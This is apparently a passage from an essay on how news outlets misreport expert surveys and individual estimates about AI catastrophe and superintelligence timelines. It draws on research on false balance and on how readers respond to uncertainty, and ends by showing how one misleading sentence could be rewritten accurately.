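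Alliancy's introduction makes a different mistake by leaving out a condition in the survey question. It says that nearly two thirds of the researchers consider a major risk within five years plausible. According to Playtech, Cybernews asked about the risk from an AI *capable of improving itself*, which 30.4% called very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. A respondent could give either answer while doubting that such an AI will exist within five years, and 35% expected self-improvement to take between three and 25 years. Alliancy mentions the condition a few lines later, but only for the 30.4%.

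Alliancy also asks in a subheading whether superintelligence is still out of reach, and reports that 69.6% of the researchers think it will take a technological breakthrough. Needing a breakthrough doesn't imply a long timeline, although it sounds as if it does. Dwarkesh Patel, for instance, thinks today's models lack something important and still expects superintelligence by 2030. Moreover, 22.3% of the respondents told Cybernews that AGI already exists, while 52.4% said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. They can hardly all have meant the same thing by AGI, even though Cybernews gave them a definition.

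### Three professors out of fifty

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause "the downfall of humanity". Omni summarized the results under the headline *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are split over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"). The story's web address refers to an 80% risk, perhaps because an earlier version of the headline did.

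The 80% comes from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, who put the risk at between 60% and 80%. They made up 6% of the sample and, as colleagues, may well have influenced each other. Other respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

Omni's final headline is much better than the number in its web address. It is accurate, and it includes the people who wouldn't give a number, whom an average or a median would have left out. A minister should probably also hear how many experts answered "We don't know enough to say."

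Omni also printed Svenska Dagbladet's definition, which covered extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI before 2050. Anyone who repeats the 80% as the chance that AI will kill everyone leaves out loss of control, the 2050 deadline and the answers of 47 of the 50 respondents.

A similar thing happened that autumn to a remark by Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish report, says Nanda believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction, and that he called this absurdly high. Its headline, however, attributes the 10% to "experts". The Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten carried what appears to be the same remark in Seetharaman and Holst (2026), *Forsker deler sin vurdering af risikoen for AI-dommedag for menneskeheden*, under a headline about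 one researcher sharing his assessment. The Danish headline is no less dramatic, since it quotes "ridiculously high", but readers can tell that the estimate is one person's. Yeni Akit's readers could reasonably think it came from a survey.

### A tentative forecast in September

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

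That claim is very cautious. Only "some" extrapolations give this date, and these are "tentative" and only "suggest" that it "could" happen. A researcher who thought there was a 15% chance of it could still sign the paper. Exame's headline was instead about AI's progress possibly becoming uncontrollable in the coming years. Automating long projects might lead to a loss of control, but people who accept the claim about automation often doubt the one about control. The headline also replaced mid-2028 with the vaguer "the coming years". Exame called the paper a study, which makes its conclusions sound like measurements, although an extrapolation also depends on assumptions about which trends will last.

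Yeni Akit gives one sentence to what is apparently the same paper, describing it as a call for politicians to oversee self-improving models, without a date or a probability. Someone who had read only that sentence would think the researchers had made a demand, rather than the forecast that Exame's readers would take away. A reader of both articles could easily think they described two papers by different groups of experts, and so count the same signatories twice.

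### Who the experts are

The press can misreport a divided group by treating its median as a shared opinion. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance" that AI could wipe out humanity. They described the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median was 5% and more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%. The magazine's own headline is also inaccurate, because a survey that accurately records alarming opinions hasn't exaggerated anything. The survey could mislead if the wrong people had answered, but Grace complains that misunderstandings of it have mostly made people underestimate how robust it is.

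Two years later, the 10% median from the next survey changed in a similar way when it was reported. TVW, which covers public affairs in Washington State, interviewed Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He said that the "sort of median view" among researchers was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". AI Impacts had asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which people might survive. It asked in December 2024, before nearly everything that has recently alarmed forecasters. Scher was speaking off the cuff and hedged twice in one sentence, but TVW printed the figure without adding the survey's date, the question's wording or the spread of answers, though any of these would have taken only a few words.

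Reporters also turn a factual judgement into a verdict on somebody's plans or motives. In a survey of 475 AI researchers by the AAAI, the association behind the 2009 panel, 76% thought that adding more computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The headline of zohaibahd's TechSpot article, *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, presented this as a judgement about strategy, which the researchers hadn't made. A company might give scaling a one in five chance of producing AGI and still invest, because the possible return is so large or because it expects to need the computers whatever method succeeds. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), an AFP story from the same period, reported that many researchers see company leaders' claims about AGI as "marketing spin". Some researchers surely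 do, but a researcher can think a forecast is wrong without thinking it's insincere.

The word "experts" often hides how many people a reporter has in mind. On 19 November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in Defense One's *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. "May" is accurate, but it would also be accurate if the experts had put the chance at 2%. Paul Christiano had said about a third that week, so the headline could have included a name and a number. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) told readers that "experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe": people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it. A month later, 28.2% of the Cybernews respondents chose a third kind of danger, which covered concentrated power, economic disruption and weakened institutions, as the biggest of the next ten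 years. Only 20.4% chose misaligned AI. These reports don't contradict each other, because Cybernews asked about risks in general and Axios asked how AI could kill everybody. But anyone who read only Axios would have a poor idea of what researchers as a whole worry about most.

Good reporting doesn't need much more space. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which 51% of AI researchers said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI. It added in the same sentence that 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral, and in the next that the survey hadn't asked when. Readers could therefore see that the majority was slim and that the result didn't indicate when researchers expected AGI.

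These cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't show how common each mistake is. In the best-known systematic study of AI coverage, published in 2018, Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute in Oxford analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. That imbalance would make the press more likely to repeat company leaders' forecasts than academics' doubts. But the study predates the first chatbots most readers have used, and it didn't assess whether reporters described experts' disagreements fairly.

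### False balance

The opposite mistake, false balance, is to make experts look evenly divided when they aren't. Climate coverage is the standard example. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it, although climate scientists were far from evenly divided.

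The psychologist Derek Koehler tested how this affects readers in experiments published in 2016. He used results from the University of Chicago's poll of economists, who agreed almost completely on some questions and were divided on others. One group of participants saw a full count of the economists on each side. Another group saw the same count plus a comment from one economist on each side.

Both groups had the count, so the comments shouldn't have changed how much agreement people saw. But people who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, and they were worse at telling the questions with a strong consensus from those without one. On the questions where nearly all the economists agreed, they were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. So it isn't enough for a reporter to print the numbers next to two opposing quotes, because readers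 seem to remember the disagreement between the quotes.

Whether two opposing quotes about superintelligence are misleading depends on the question. TVW's story set Scher's 10% against Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown. That's a roughly fair picture of opinion about extinction or permanent disempowerment, since researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey split about evenly between those who gave at least 10% and those who gave less. In a debate about whether AGI is possible at all, one speaker on each side would make a fringe view look like half the field, because only four of Cybernews' respondents (3.9%) said that nobody can build it. An evenly split debate about whether AI safety deserves more research would also mislead, because 72% of the AI Impacts respondents want more.

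### Telling readers that nobody is sure

Reporters may leave out the spread because they fear that readers will stop trusting the number or the people behind it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether readers do in five experiments with 5,780 participants, published in 2020. Participants read about figures such as unemployment or migration. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the figure could be higher or lower. One experiment took place on the BBC News website, with a real news story.

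People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. A numerical range had little or no effect on trust in the figure or its source. So the fear that reporting uncertainty undermines trust seems exaggerated, at least for official statistics, and a reporter who writes "between 30% and 80%" has less to worry about than one who writes that experts aren't sure.

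But statisticians can measure unemployment, and their ranges are usually far narrower than the spread of AI researchers' forecasts. A reader might well trust an unemployment figure with a small margin of error but dismiss a forecast with a huge range as worthless. The experiments also tested uncertainty about a number, while a range of forecasts combines that uncertainty with disagreement between people.

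Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review suggests that this difference matters. They went through dozens of experiments on how the public reacts to uncertainty in science, and sorted the kinds of uncertainty into four:

- gaps in what scientists know
- technical uncertainty, such as error ranges and probabilities
- the general point that science is never certain
- disagreement among scientists, which they call consensus uncertainty

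Technical uncertainty usually had either a positive effect or no effect on outcomes such as trust and belief in the scientists' claims. Disagreement among scientists was the kind of uncertainty that most often had negative effects.

Forecasts about superintelligence contain both technical uncertainty and disagreement between experts, in roughly equal amounts on FRI's panel. A reporter who writes that "the typical expert gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065" is describing technical uncertainty. Writing that "some experts expect it in five years and others in fifty" would present the forecasts as disagreement, and would probably make readers trust the whole field less. A reporter could therefore make the same survey look more credible by describing the typical expert's uncertainty instead of the gap between experts.

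In experiments on how people respond to reports of scientific disagreement, a "negative effect" often means that people became less convinced of the scientists' conclusion. That's a loss if the scientists do agree, as they do on the causes of global warming. If they really don't, a reader who becomes less convinced has understood the situation. The real harm would be in going further and deciding that all the experts are guessing, or that she can pick whichever one she likes.

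### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

Melanie Mitchell claimed in the Munk debate that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were also more worried about the immediate harms to begin with. This is good evidence against the claim that worrying about extinction makes readers worry less about everything else. But critics might reply that newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, and the experiments tested neither. The experiments also didn't test what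 readers conclude about expert opinion, so they can't show whether a headline like Yeni Akit's makes people think all experts agree.

None of these experiments tested what readers believe about experts after reading about AI timelines or surveys of AI risk. Applying the results of Koehler, van der Bles, or Gustafson and Rice to superintelligence is extrapolation. It's plausible, since reading about two opposing economists is probably much like reading about two opposing computer scientists. But readers may also have strong feelings about AI, or expect forecasts of the future to be wild.

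Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing people different versions of the latest AI Impacts result. One group would read that researchers see a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, a second would get the median and the spread, and a third would read one quote from Scher and one from LeCun. Everyone would then estimate what share of the researchers gave at least 10%. The right answer is 51%, so the experimenters could measure how badly each version misled people as well as how much it worried them.

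### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a newspaper prints the sentence "Experts predict that AI will help solve one of the greatest problems in mathematics by 2040." It resembles many real ones, and the survey behind it is good, but it doesn't say who the experts are. LEAP (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks and only 63 were computer scientists, which may surprise readers who assume they were all AI engineers.

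"Predict" is also wrong, because FRI asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, and assisting is much easier than solving. The median answer for 2040 was 60%, so the typical expert thought it fairly likely but would not have been very surprised if it didn't happen.

The spread matters most and is the easiest part to leave out. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of experts' answers whenever someone presents a survey of AI timelines, and that would work here too. The sentence should also say when the experts answered, because that was more than a year before the claimed proof of one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof holds up, nobody should quote the 60% as a current opinion.

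If there is room only for a headline, "Experts split on whether AI will help crack a great maths problem by 2040" would do. With room for a full sentence, the newspaper could print this:

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Their median answer was 60%, but a quarter of them said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less.
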